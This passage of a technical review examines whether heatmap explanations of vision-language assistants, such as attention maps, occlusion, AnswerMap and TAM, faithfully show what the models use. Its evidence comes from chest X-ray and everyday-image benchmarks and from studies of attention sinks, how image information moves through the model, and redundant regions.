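Their other evidence that LLaVA-RAD barely uses the image, the 0.005 in the table, is weaker. This number is the share of the effect that falls inside the box, and a model that relied heavily on something outside the box would also have a low share. They classify Qwen3-VL as using the image even though its share is only 0.031. The change in margin when the image is replaced with a blank one would show how much each model uses the image.

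Qwen3-VL's heatmap would rank best of the five by overlap alone, with 19.8% of its attention inside the box, but only 3.1% of the occlusion effect is there. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe its maps as nearly uniform in their example images. A uniform map's share inside the box equals the fraction of the image the box covers, so the 19.8% may reflect large boxes more than focus on the finding.

### Other heatmap methods and a second dataset

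Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared six methods with the absolute effects for the MedGemma models. Winsor-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM.

| Method | Base | Targeted LoRA | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.263 | −0.202 | −0.253 |
| Attention rollout | −0.257 | −0.178 | −0.238 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | −0.243 | −0.189 | −0.258 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.276 | −0.208 | −0.281 |
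| Winsor-CAM | −0.059 | +0.052 | +0.040 |
| RISE | +0.010 | +0.009 | +0.009 |

In the base model, the correlation between attention and the effect of hiding a patch fell from −0.098 with signed effects to −0.263 with absolute effects, so hiding patches with more attention tends to have a smaller effect in either direction. Changing the fill used to hide patches never produced a positive correlation.

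The result for RISE is a reason for caution about judging heatmaps by their correlation with occlusion effect maps. RISE also works by hiding parts of the image, yet its maps are unrelated to the occlusion effect maps, even with 1,500 masks per image. Sadanandan and Behzadan explain that the models barely respond to random masking, which leaves RISE with a nearly uniform map. Another possible reason is that RISE measures a patch's effect while many other patches are also hidden, so the two methods measure different things. Without a check of how reproducible the occlusion effect maps are, it is hard to say how high a correlation any method could reach.

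On VinDr-CXR, with 300 questions per model, the correlations with raw attention were slightly positive (0.061 for both the base model and the targeted version, and 0.053 for the full version). The negative correlation on PadChest is therefore not a general property of attention in these models. On both datasets, the relationship is too weak for the heatmap to indicate what the model used.

CheXagent doesn't expose the attention that links its text to the image, so Sadanandan and Behzadan tested the model without a heatmap. They hid the region in the radiologist's box, then a random region of the same size, and compared the drops in margin. On PadChest the difference was 0.038, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.100, so hiding the box had no clearly larger effect than hiding a random region. On VinDr-CXR the difference was 0.568 with a grey fill and 0.692 with blur. The grey square's unnatural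 look probably didn't cause the effect, since blur produced a larger one. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that CheXagent relies on the right region when the boxes match the style of annotation it has learned. The datasets may also differ in the size of the boxes or the kinds of finding, and the test doesn't separate these explanations.

### Do the classifiers pass where the assistants fail?

Sadanandan and Behzadan use the two classifiers to argue that their tests can detect a good heatmap, so the assistants' poor results must come from the heatmaps. Their numbers only partly support this argument.

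The comparison on CheXlocalize used two measures. The hit rate, from a test called the pointing game, is how often a map's highest point fell inside the radiologist's outline. The second measure is the share of the map's total that lay inside the outline. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 had a hit rate of 37.5% and a share of 20.9%. Raw attention from the full LoRA version of MedGemma did slightly better on both, at 42.9% and 21.4%, and gradient-weighted attention reached hit rates of up to 51%. With raw attention, the base MedGemma had a much lower hit rate of 7.2%, and LLaVA-RAD and Qwen3-VL almost never hit the outline.

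The gaps over shuffled maps, which serve as a control, don't consistently favour the classifier either. A third measure, pixel average precision, is higher when a map ranks the pixels inside the outline above the others. On this measure, DenseNet's gap was 0.074, and the gap for raw attention from the targeted LoRA version was 0.107.

The insertion test separates the models no better. DenseNet's map had an insertion area of 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order, a gain of 0.024. For the assistants, Sadanandan and Behzadan report only that the differences from random were at most 0.024 in size, which they call uniformly small. An effect of the same size can't count as a pass for one model and a failure for another. DenseNet's gain is statistically significant (p < 0.0001), which suggests that it is consistent across images but doesn't show that it is large.

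Most importantly, the paper doesn't report the correlation between the classifiers' heatmaps and an occlusion effect map. It states in one place that the classifiers pass all three axes, and in another that DenseNet passes the annotation and insertion tests. Without that correlation, we can't tell whether a good heatmap would score 0.5 or 0.1 on this test. The comparison also changes both the type of model and the heatmap method, because the classifiers' maps come from Grad-CAM and most of the assistants' maps come from attention.

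The classifiers therefore don't show that the test works. The finding that attention is nearly unrelated to the measured effects in these assistants still holds, but it is based only on the correlations.

It also applies only to attention averaged over many heads, and averaging may hide the few that matter. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) ranks heads by the estimated drop in a word's score if the head could no longer attend to the image. To explain the word "sheep" in a caption by LLaVA-1.5, it kept 71 of the model's 1,024 heads. Across six models, blocking the heads it selected affected the predicted word more than blocking heads chosen by any of five other criteria.

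Studies outside medicine have also found that attended regions can matter. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, hid the 30% of patches that received the most attention in three families of assistant, and accuracy fell by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points. Hiding any 30% of an image might lower accuracy, so this drop needs to be compared with the drop from hiding random patches. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on V* Bench, a set of questions about small details, using a model with a built-in component for locating evidence. Hiding the regions this component attended to most cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding random regions cut it to 77.7%. So attention can be faithful in at least some designs.

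### Showing one strip at a time

*AnswerMap*, developed mainly at the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, draws a map by showing parts of the image instead of hiding them. This avoids the problem of duplicated evidence, because another racket in the photograph can't make up for a missing one.

The method cuts the image into K horizontal and K vertical strips. It shows the assistant each strip alone and asks whether the thing named in the query is present. The score of a strip is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No":

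p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the raw scores for the two words. The value of the cell where row i crosses column j is the product

M_ij = p_i(row) · p_j(column)

so a cell gets a high value only if both of its strips do. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 passes, compared with 65 for occlusion on the same grid. With Qwen3-VL-4B, this took 0.41 seconds instead of 1.80. The method needs only the probabilities of two words, so it also runs on closed models such as GPT-6-sol, whose weights are not public.

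Scoring strips instead of individual cells saves computation, but it can give high scores to empty cells. Suppose an image has one racket in the top left quarter and another in the bottom right. All four strips of a 2 × 2 grid then contain a racket. If each strip scores 0.9, every cell gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, including the two empty ones. *AnswerMap* acknowledges this limitation. Strips can also become too thin to recognize anything. In a test with 296 queries, agreement with the model's own pointing was highest with six strips in each direction and nearly vanished with 40. Multiplying the maps from a 3 × 3 and a 5 × 5 grid also takes 16 passes and did slightly better than six strips.

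### Agreement with the model's own pointing

The developers tested their maps in two ways. In the agreement test, they asked the assistant to point at the object in the query, then checked whether the map was high at that point. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that the cell containing the point has a higher map value than a random cell, so chance is 0.5. In the deletion test, they covered the eight highest cells of an 8 × 8 grid with grey, asked the question again, and counted how often the answer changed. They used only questions that the assistant had answered correctly.

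The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The pointing test uses RefCOCOg, a set of descriptions of objects in photographs. The deletion test uses TextVQA, whose questions are about text in images, and GQA, whose questions are about objects and their relations. Transformer-MM combines gradient-weighted attention across layers. TAM's figures come from a slightly different setup because it explains a generated word.

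| Map | Pointing AUC | TextVQA answers changed | GQA answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 × 8 | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Transformer-MM relevancy | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

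With the 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 grids combined, the AUC rose to 0.853. The developers contrast this with 0.38 for attention, but the gap is partly due to how they chose the attention layer. They swept all the layers for the best one, yet the one they chose had a lower AUC than the last layer. They may have chosen it by how well the centre of the map tracked the point, a measure on which it does lead. On Qwen3-VL-8B, attention from the best layer had an AUC of 0.634, the strongest result among the competing methods, so attention doesn't fail this test on every model.

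Two controls show that the AnswerMap result depends on the image, not on a fixed position or the wording of the query. With a blank image, the map was flat and the AUC was exactly 0.5. This result was almost certain, because the horizontal strips of a blank image are all identical, as are the vertical strips. The more informative control used the image from another example but kept the original point. The AUC was then 0.475, and the centre of the map was farther from the point than the centre of the image was.

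Agreement with the model's pointing still measures only whether the model's answers are consistent, not what caused them. "Is there a racket in this strip?" and "Where is the racket?" are two versions of the same question, and a model that recognizes rackets will usually answer both correctly. If the model says "Yes" to "Is there a tennis racket?" mainly because of the court, the strips and the pointing will still agree on the racket, and neither will reveal the court's role. A separate object detector would pass the agreement test and both controls without any access to the assistant.

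Pointing is also a poor reference when the model is bad at it. For the medical assistant Lingshu-7B, the developers got no usable coordinates for 30% of the queries, and its points fell inside the correct box only 46.7% of the time. The centre of the AnswerMap fell inside the box 57.7% of the time, so the agreement test would have penalized the map in cases where it was right and the model's point was wrong. In the chest X-ray benchmark of Xiong and colleagues, boxes the models named themselves matched the verified regions less well than occlusion did.

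### Deletion and altered images

The deletion test is stronger evidence because it measures an effect on the answer. It also isn't circular, since AnswerMap doesn't use the effects of hiding regions. Hiding the region AnswerMap picked changed 53.4% of the TextVQA answers, compared with 8.2% for a random region, and blurring gave almost the same result. Hiding the region picked by attention changed answers more than twice as often as hiding a random region on TextVQA, but slightly less often on GQA.

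AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is much less certain. It was 4.6 percentage points on Qwen3-VL-4B, but 0.8 on the 8-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions and 0.4 on InternVL3.5-8B. Each rate comes from at most 400 questions and has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so this test doesn't show a clear difference in how important the regions found by the two methods are. AnswerMap's clear advantage is that it needs a quarter as many passes.

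The random control is also easy to beat, because its eight cells are scattered over the picture. AnswerMap multiplies rows by columns, so its highest-valued cells tend to form a block or a band, which can cover a whole word.

Both the probe and the deletion test show the model altered images, and a narrow strip also removes the context in which the original answer arose. Results in the developers' appendix suggest that such alterations can change answers by themselves. For some questions, the model's answer stayed the same when the developers deleted the entire image. Deleting just the AnswerMap region changed 22.0% of those answers on Qwen3-VL-4B and 31.1% on the 8-billion-parameter version. The region can't have been necessary for these answers, since the model also gave them without the image. Perhaps the model misreads a partly covered word but falls back on its language prior when the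 picture is blank.

A similar reading may apply to invented objects. Hiding the map's region changed 69.5% of the false "Yes" answers on the POPE benchmark, compared with 11.2% for a random region. Something in the map's region evidently supported the false claim, perhaps a similar-looking object. The developers nevertheless describe such claims as anchored nowhere, and report that a false "Yes" tends to have a weaker map than a correct one.

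AnswerMap also does not use the answer it is supposed to explain. The probe contains only the query, so for "What is the player holding?" the map is the same whether the assistant says "racket" or "towel". The map does not show whether the answer depended on the image, either. The developers found that its highest value predicted this no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49. For the question about the colour of a ripe banana, the strips containing the banana could score highly even if the assistant took the answer "yellow" entirely from the text.

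## Why a map can look right and fail

A region map can cover the right object and still fail a faithfulness test, either because the map is wrong about what the assistant used or because the test can't detect that the map is right. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to know how information travels from the pixels to the answer.

### Attention sinks

Attention maps often have bright spots that are unrelated to the question. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows maps from LLaVA-1.5-7B in which much of the attention from the word "banana" goes to patches without a banana. The spots also stay in the same places whichever word the map is for, so the words can't be causing them.

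These attention sinks have a recognizable signature inside the model. Each token's vector has thousands of entries, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B two of them, numbers 1415 and 2533, become extremely large in sinks. Kang and colleagues measure this with

φ(x) = max(|x₁₄₁₅|, |x₂₅₃₃|) / √( (1/D) · Σ_d x_d² )

where D is the number of entries, and count a token as a sink if φ is at least 20. In one example, φ was 5.8 for a relevant patch and above 50 for a sink. The same two entries are large in the token that marks the beginning of the text, which is a well-known sink in language models.

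To test whether the sinks matter, Kang and colleagues stopped the text tokens from attending to them, so no information could pass directly from the sinks to the text. The model's performance barely changed, but it fell significantly when they blocked the same number of random image tokens.

A token can receive a lot of attention and contribute little because attention is only one of two factors. What token j adds to the text token that attends to it has the size

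α_j · ‖x_j W‖

where α_j is the attention weight and x_j W is the content that the token passes on. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.30 and content of length 0.1, while a racket patch has a weight of 0.05 and content of length 2. The sink contributes 0.03 and the racket patch 0.10, although the attention map makes the sink look six times as important. Kang and colleagues measured this product and found that it was much lower for sinks than for other image tokens.

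*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found a common cause of image sinks in ten models from four families. How much attention a token receives depends on its key, a vector that the model compares with other tokens' queries. The keys of image sinks point in the same direction as the key of the text sink. Image sinks therefore take attention from the text sink, and when they lose that attention, it returns to the text sink instead of spreading over the rest of the image.

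A similar experiment is less conclusive. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) replaced the 1% of image tokens whose vectors were unusually long. These tokens may overlap with the sinks. LLaVA-1.5-7B then named 59.5% of the objects they asked about, compared with 58.1% before. But replacing a random 1% made no difference either, so replacing so few tokens may be too mild a test. Kang and colleagues did find a contrast with random tokens, which is better evidence.

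When attention sinks are present, a map can record the attention weights correctly without showing what the model used. Deletion reveals this because hiding the brightest patches has little effect, and so does a question swap, because the bright patches don't move. *AnswerMap* reports that the centre of the attention map stayed in nearly the same place whichever object the query named, and attributes this to sinks.

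A tester can remove sinks from a map by leaving out every token above the threshold for φ. That cleans up the picture, but it doesn't show that the remaining attention is faithful. Attention may still favour certain positions, for example. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) reports that assistants pay disproportionate attention to the border of the image, and measures this with

enrichment = (share of attention on the border patches) / (share of patches on the border)

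The outermost ring of a 24 × 24 grid has 92 of the 576 patches, or 16%. A map with 32% of its attention on the ring has an enrichment of 2, which would be suspicious if it recurred across many unrelated photographs.

### Information that has already moved into the text

In most assistants, the image tokens come first, then the question and then the answer, and each token can use information only from the tokens before it. Image information can therefore reach the answer directly or through the question's tokens. An attention map from the answer to the image shows only the direct route.

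The indirect route became prominent with a 2024 study of InternVL2-76B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked the larger model to describe 80 photographs. The question's tokens made up less than 5% of the sequence but received over 60% of the attention from the answer. The researchers then blocked one route at a time and compared the objects in the new description with those in the original, using the F1 score:

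F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of objects in the new description that the original mentioned, and recall is the share of the original's objects that the new one kept. With the direct route blocked, F1 averaged 0.4. In one example with that score, the model still mentioned an elderly man, glasses and a hat, but it left out the kitchen around him and invented a beard and trees. When the researchers instead stopped the question's tokens from attending to the image, F1 fell to zero, even though the model could still use the image directly when writing its answer.

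The zero is hard to interpret because the intervention puts the model in an unusual state, with question tokens that have never received image information, and may have disrupted it in other ways. The result doesn't prove that all image information reaches the answer through the question tokens. Kaduri and colleagues also found that fine details, such as an object's attributes, come directly from the matching image tokens.

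They also found that blocking both routes from layer 40 of 80 onwards hardly changed the descriptions, so most of the necessary image information had already reached the text by then. An attention map from later layers comes too late to show where that information came from. For the racket question, information from the image might pass into the word "racket" in the middle layers, and from there into the answer. The answer's own attention to the image could then be weak or misplaced even though the racket in the image determined the answer.

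Attention heads can steer an answer without being necessary for it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identifies 32 heads, in layers 19 to 34, that attend to the image region a question refers to. Copying these heads' queries from one run of the model into another redirected the answer in 74.0% of cases, compared with 0.0% for the same number of random heads from the same layers. But blocking the 32 heads from attending to the image left the original answer unchanged in 88.2% of cases. A map drawn from these heads would show a region that can influence the answer through them, although the model can usually get the same information another way.

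The most important attention heads also sit at different depths in different assistants. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that very few heads account for most of the causal effect when a model names an object or draws a box around it. These heads are mostly in the early to middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and the middle to late layers of InternVL3.5. Naming and box drawing rely on largely different heads, though box drawing also depends on the naming heads. A range of layers that produces good attention maps for LLaVA may therefore miss the important heads in InternVL, and a map from the box-drawing heads may explain little about a yes-or-no answer.

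Averaging over all heads doesn't always hide the important ones. In examples from *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), attention averaged over all heads fell on the object the model had to find, as did attention averaged over 20 selected heads. Masking those 20 heads removed most of the attention on the object and displaced the predicted box. So, at least for this task, attention on the object was part of how the model found it.

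When image information has moved into the question tokens, a map of the answer's direct attention to the image is incomplete and should fail a deletion test. Hiding pixels and encoding the image again affects both the direct route and the route through the question. A test that only blocks attention from the answer to the image is misleading here, because it would suggest that the image hardly mattered when the evidence had arrived through the question. Attention rollout, relevance propagation and gradients taken at the image tokens can all follow the indirect route, so they are preferable in principle, but this doesn't guarantee a faithful map.

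### Mixing in the encoder

The encoder also mixes information across patches before the decoder receives it, so a map over tokens marks where the evidence ended up, which may not be where it appeared in the image.

The closest measurements come from Schaumlöffel and colleagues, who replaced selected visual tokens at the decoder's input with an average token. They used 2,248 objects in everyday photographs. Every model they tested recognized these objects in the original images but missed them after an inpainting program replaced them with background, so context alone should seldom have been enough to identify them. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The box score is the average success rate at three levels of overlap with the true box.

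| Tokens replaced | Share of all tokens | Objects named | Box score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.1% | 35.3% |
| Object without its two outer rings | 1% | 57.8% | 34.7% |
| Object without its outer ring | 3% | 55.3% | 31.7% |
| Whole object | 8% | 19.4% | 5.9% |
| Object and one ring around it | 14% | 11.3% | 0.7% |
| Object and two rings around it | 21% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Top tokens by integrated gradients | 8% | 44.0% | 15.8% |
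| Random tokens | 8% | 56.6% | 35.1% |
| Random tokens | 48% | 54.8% | 25.7% |

The model still named the object 19.4% of the time after every token that touched it was replaced. Replacing one more ring of tokens lowered this to 11.3%, a far larger drop than replacing a few more random tokens would cause, so the neighbouring tokens held some information about the object. Mixing would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary context, such as the hand next to a racket. The selection of images makes context a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

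An average object covers about 46 tokens, roughly a 7 × 7 block. Replacing the tokens inside the object's outer ring lowered performance by less than three percentage points, so the ring alone was nearly enough. The ring's tokens may have absorbed information from the middle, or the object's edge may be recognizable by itself. Hiding the same patches in the pixels before encoding the image would help separate these explanations, because the encoder could not then copy information from the middle into the ring.

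In another experiment, shuffling all the image tokens barely changed how many objects the models named. LLaVA-1.5-7B named 62.4% of the objects, slightly more than before, though its box score fell from 35.3% to 1.9%. InternVL3.5-8B went from naming 83.3% of the objects to 81.2%. To name an object, the decoder therefore mostly needs the tokens' content, which the encoder has already produced and which includes any information it mixed in from other parts of the image.

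Here the map can identify the right tokens but highlight the wrong part of the photograph. It would pass a test that drops tokens but might fail one that changes pixels. People read a heatmap as showing which parts of the photograph mattered, so the pixel test is the one to trust, provided the fill isn't responsible for the result. Nobody seems to have measured how far information about an object typically spreads between tokens in these encoders. The table suggests that much of it stays in tokens on or next to the object, but it covers only objects that the models needed in order to answer.

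### Redundant regions

When two regions contain the same evidence, a test that hides one region at a time can wrongly reject a correct map. In the earlier four-region photograph, hiding either racket alone lowers the probability of "Yes" only from 0.90 to 0.88, while hiding both lowers it to 0.20. The table uses the same invented probabilities to compare three ways of measuring each region's effect.

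| Region | Fall when hidden alone | Rise when shown alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B (racket) | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| C or D (court) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

A map that marks both rackets is correct, but hiding one region at a time makes the rackets look almost as unimportant as the court. The Shapley value gives the rackets most of the credit because it also counts each racket's effect when the other is hidden. The four values add up to 0.80, the difference in score between the full and the empty image.

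InternVL3.5 has duplicated evidence built into its design. The version that Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested receives each photograph twice, as a small overview and as a set of detailed tiles. Replacing the object's tokens in the overview lowered the share of objects named by 9.5 percentage points, and replacing them in the tiles lowered it by 6.6. Replacing both lowered it by 50.1, about three times the sum of the separate losses. The paper describes this as synergy rather than redundancy. By the four-term difference from the benchmark of Ky and colleagues, it is redundancy, because each view can largely stand in for the other:

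83.3 − 76.7 − 73.8 + 33.2 = −34.0

The terms are the percentages of objects the model names with both views intact, only the overview intact, only the tiles intact, and neither intact. A tester who drops tokens from only one view would wrongly conclude that the object hardly mattered. The tester can avoid this problem by changing the pixels before the model creates the two views.

Duplication across an image also seems common. Replacing a random 48% of the tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy in naming objects by 3.3 percentage points and InternVL3.5's by only 1.6. Lan and colleagues found similarly small drops on yes-or-no questions. These results show that scattered tokens can replace one another, but not that separate objects duplicate each other's evidence, as the two rackets do.

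Attention maps have this problem in practice. According to *AnswerMap*'s summary, *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that attention is more faithful for some inputs than for others, and that often no single attended region is necessary.

Such a result could mean that the attended regions duplicate each other, in which case the map may be right. It could also mean that the model attended to regions it didn't need, in which case the map is wrong. Hiding the regions one by one can't separate the two. A tester can instead proceed as follows:

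1. Hide all the attended regions together, and compare the drop in the target score with the drop from hiding areas of the same size and shape elsewhere. A much larger drop means that the attended regions matter as a group.
2. If the drop is small, show only the attended regions and compare the score with that of an empty image. A clear rise means that they contain sufficient evidence and that the rest of the picture contains more of it.
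3. If neither step has a clear effect, the map probably marks regions that the answer doesn't depend on.

In the racket example, a map that marks only A fails the first step, since B remains, but passes the second, where the score rises from 0.10 to 0.84. This map is incomplete because it marks only one of two sufficient regions. A map that marks both passes the first step. Redundancy between the image and the question is harder to deal with, since hiding any combination of regions leaves the score unchanged.

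### Finding the object without explaining the answer

A map may also outline the racket only because those patches depict a racket. TAM is open to this error. According to Wahba and colleagues, it compares the final-layer vector of each image token with the weights for the word it explains, then reduces interference from earlier words and filters out noise. A racket patch can therefore match the word "racket" well whether the model answered "Yes" because of the racket or because of the court.

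Maps for small words show how hard it can be to tell what an outline means. In a caption about a woman leading a horse, Wahba and colleagues' method, WISH, marks the woman for the opening "A" and the horse for the "a" that introduces it, in each case before the model has written the noun. They call this look-ahead grounding. To test it, they hide the cells that rank highest in the map of "a" and measure how far the log-probability of "horse" falls. From this they subtract the average fall when they choose the cells from the maps of other function words in the caption:

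score = δ_horse(map of "a") − average of δ_horse(maps of the other function words)

A positive score shows that the map of "a" marks a region that matters specifically for "horse". It doesn't show that the region mattered for "a", because the score leaves out the probability of "a". The model may well be preparing the noun while it writes the article, in which case the map is a reasonable picture of that preparation but still doesn't explain why the model wrote "a" and not "the". The TAM paper takes the opposite view and uses a measure that penalizes maps of function words for highlighting parts of the image, so the same map of "a" would do well on one measure and badly on the other.

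Attention can also land on a plausible region when the answer is wrong:

- Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, found that invented objects receive as much visual attention in the middle and late layers as real ones, so a bright region doesn't show that the object is there.
- *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases where the attention map finds the right region but the text gives it a wrong attribute. The paper interprets this as a made-up justification that overrides what the model saw. The model may also simply have misread the region, which a map of locations can't show.
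- *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that deep layers often focus on the right evidence even when the answer is wrong. Highlighting that evidence for the model improved its answers, which suggests that the region held useful information that the model had not fully used.

A map that only finds the object is wrong as an explanation if the answer depended on something else, however accurate its outline. It will still pass tests that compare it with human boxes or with the model's own pointing. Parameter randomization won't catch it either, because recognizing a racket, unlike detecting edges, takes learned weights. Comparing the effects of hiding different regions should expose the error. In photographs where hiding the court changes "Yes" to "No" and hiding the racket doesn't, a faithful map has to highlight the court. This failure differs from that of the chest X-ray assistants, which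 had weak or negative correlations but whose attention also often missed the finding.

### Attention and correct answers

People may also trust an answer more when its attention map is sharply focused. Mann and colleagues tested whether focus predicts correctness on 3,090 questions. They measured each map's entropy, which is high when attention is spread out, and counted its separate bright areas. Correctness had a correlation of −0.012 with entropy and 0.001 with the number of areas, neither clearly different from zero. A classifier trained on 11 features of the attention predicted correctness with 52% to 55% accuracy, close to guessing.

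More detailed attention data contain some information about whether an answer is correct. A classifier that used attention from all 32 layers of one model reached an AUC of 0.725, where 0.5 is chance. But one that used a single internal vector reached 0.956, so most of the evidence about correctness lies outside the attention maps.

*Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with Mann and colleagues' but is compatible with it. It traces attention between image patches and measures the share involving objects relevant to the question, which averaged 13.1% for correct answers and 4.2% for wrong ones. Mann and colleagues measured how focused the attention was, wherever it fell, while this study measured how much of it involved the relevant objects. Part of the gap between correct and wrong answers may come from object size, since large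 objects are easier to answer questions about and cover more patches.

Neither result measures faithfulness. A map that doesn't predict whether an answer is correct is of little use for detecting errors, but it may still accurately show what the model used.

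## Which methods pass, and how the measure reorders them

No explanation method has passed every kind of test, partly because no one has run all the tests on a single method. Researchers usually test a new method on one or two measures, and the results for competing methods come from different assistants and images. Across the published results, several methods rank near the top on one measure and near the bottom on another.

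### The results side by side

The table combines six sets of results:

- **Object overlap** is the IoU between the map for an object word in a caption and the object's outline, for Qwen2-VL-2B on COCO. The figures come from *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, except the one for LLaVA-CAM, which Liang and colleagues report.
- **Deletion at 30%** comes from Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, who tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,000 COCO images. It is the normalized log-likelihood of the answer, in percent, after deletion of the top 30% of pixels. Lower is better.
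- **Synergy** is the lead over a random order in the benchmark of Ky and colleagues.
- **X-ray IoU** is the overlap with the verified ImaGenome boxes of Xiong and colleagues.
- **Occlusion correlation** is the correlation with absolute occlusion effects that Sadanandan and Behzadan measured for the base MedGemma.
- **Answers changed** is the share of TextVQA answers that changed in *AnswerMap*'s deletion test.

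| Method | Object overlap (%) | Deletion at 30% | Synergy | X-ray IoU (%) | Occlusion correlation | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 8.2 | 73.5 | – | 15.9 | −0.26 | 18.8 |
| Attention rollout | 5.7 | 58.5 | 0.028 | 2.7 | −0.26 | 9.5 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 1.3 | – | 0.026 | 39.2 | −0.24 | 36.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.2 | 78.3 | 0.011 | 34.5 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | – | – | 0.016 | 11.7 | −0.28 | – |
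| AttnLRP | 9.9 | 52.9 | 0.029 | – | – | – |
| LLaVA-CAM | 24.8 | – | 0.008 | – | – | – |
| TAM | 27.4 | 73.3 | 0.008 | – | – | 33.2 |
| RISE | – | – | – | 19.2 | 0.01 | – |
| Occlusion | – | – | – | 22.2 | – | 48.8 |
| Uninformative control | – | – | 0 | 39 | 0 | 8.2 |

A dash marks a missing figure. The control for X-ray IoU is a box around the whole image. "Gradient-weighted attention" covers several variants, which may explain some of the variation across that row. Each column uses different assistants and images, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

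AttnLRP looks strong on deletion and synergy, but it has no results in the last three columns. iGOS++, EAGLE, GLIMPSE and VTRACE are missing from the table because they were tested in other ways. No method in the table has a result for the parameter randomization test.

Five methods have figures for both object overlap and deletion. Ranking them from best to worst on each measure gives a rank correlation of −0.3. Five methods and two different Qwen models are too few to show a real conflict, but nothing here suggests that maps with high object overlap also do well on deletion.

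### Attention rollout, from second place to last

Attention rollout has the second-highest synergy score of the eight methods in that benchmark. It also has the lowest X-ray IoU in the table, and hiding its top region changed only 9.5% of TextVQA answers, compared with 8.2% for a random region.

Part of the contrast may come from how much of the map each test uses. The X-ray benchmark and *AnswerMap*'s deletion test use only about the top tenth of the map, while the synergy score averages over the whole ranking. Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single test. Among their six distinct maps, rollout came fifth on COCO deletion at a budget of 5% but third at 30%. Rollout's brightest patches may be attention sinks, with more useful patches ranked just below them.

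However, the budget can't fully explain rollout's poor results. On the X-rays, only 12.7% of the area rollout marked lay inside the reference boxes. These boxes cover about 39% of an average image, so marking random pixels should have done better. Rollout's correlation of −0.26 with the occlusion effects doesn't depend on a budget, because it uses every patch. Both results come from medical images, and rollout may work better on everyday photographs.

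The synergy score also depends on how well a method ranks the words of the question. Rollout ranked words very well for LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE, which could have raised its score there even without a good map of the image.

Rollout can get two very different ranks even within a single study. Yuan and colleagues tested eight methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, using the model's written reasoning and final answer as the target. When they removed only image patches on MMMU-Pro, rollout came second on insertion, with an area of 0.604, and sixth on deletion, with 0.444. Both curves used the same assistant, images, answers and maps. Duplicated evidence can produce this result, as in the example with two rackets.

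So rollout gives some information about general-purpose assistants when a test uses much of its ranking of image regions. But the brightest spots, which people look at in a heatmap, are a poor guide to what the assistant relies on.

### TAM and the overlap score

TAM has the highest object overlap in the table, and overlap is mainly what its developers designed it to improve. The TAM paper states that its measures "focus on plausibility instead of faithfulness". It uses two of them. Obj-IoU compares the map for an object word with the object's outline, after an automatic threshold has divided the map into bright and dark areas. Func-IoU is the share of the image that stays dark in the map for a function word, such as "is" or "the". The overall score is their harmonic mean:

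F1-IoU = 2 · Obj-IoU · Func-IoU / (Obj-IoU + Func-IoU)

On COCO, TAM scores 27.4% on Obj-IoU (objects) and 68.4% on Func-IoU (function words), for a combined score of 39.1%. Rollout's maps are dark almost everywhere, so it scores 96.5% on Func-IoU but 5.7% on Obj-IoU, for a combined 10.8%. AttnLRP leads the synergy benchmark, but its combined score here is 16.7%, less than half of TAM's.

TAM's design suits this score because it subtracts a weighted combination of the maps for earlier words, which removes much of the brightness from the maps of function words. Adding the subtraction to a version that only filtered out noise raised Func-IoU from 43.3% to 68.4%, but Obj-IoU only from 24.8% to 27.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from darker maps for function words. Those maps should be dark only if the model chose the words without using the image, and overlap can't determine whether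 it did.

The paper also argues that deletion tests are invalid for assistants. Hiding part of the image changes the generated text, so the word being explained may disappear or appear in a different context. This is a good objection to tests that generate a new answer at each step, but it doesn't apply to teacher forcing.

Later studies ran such tests on TAM, with mixed results. On COCO at a budget of 15%, Gong and colleagues found that TAM had the best insertion score, 23.5 against 14.4 for the second-best map, but ranked fifth of six on deletion.

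Chen and colleagues compared TAM with iGOS++ on single words in captions, using the insertion and deletion curves and the pointing game, here with boxes around the objects. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TAM had the better insertion area (0.577 against 0.482) and the better deletion area (0.317 against 0.348), but it hit the box in 54% of cases, compared with 67% for iGOS++. Their designs would suggest the reverse, because TAM's developers aimed for overlap with objects and iGOS++ optimizes the curves.

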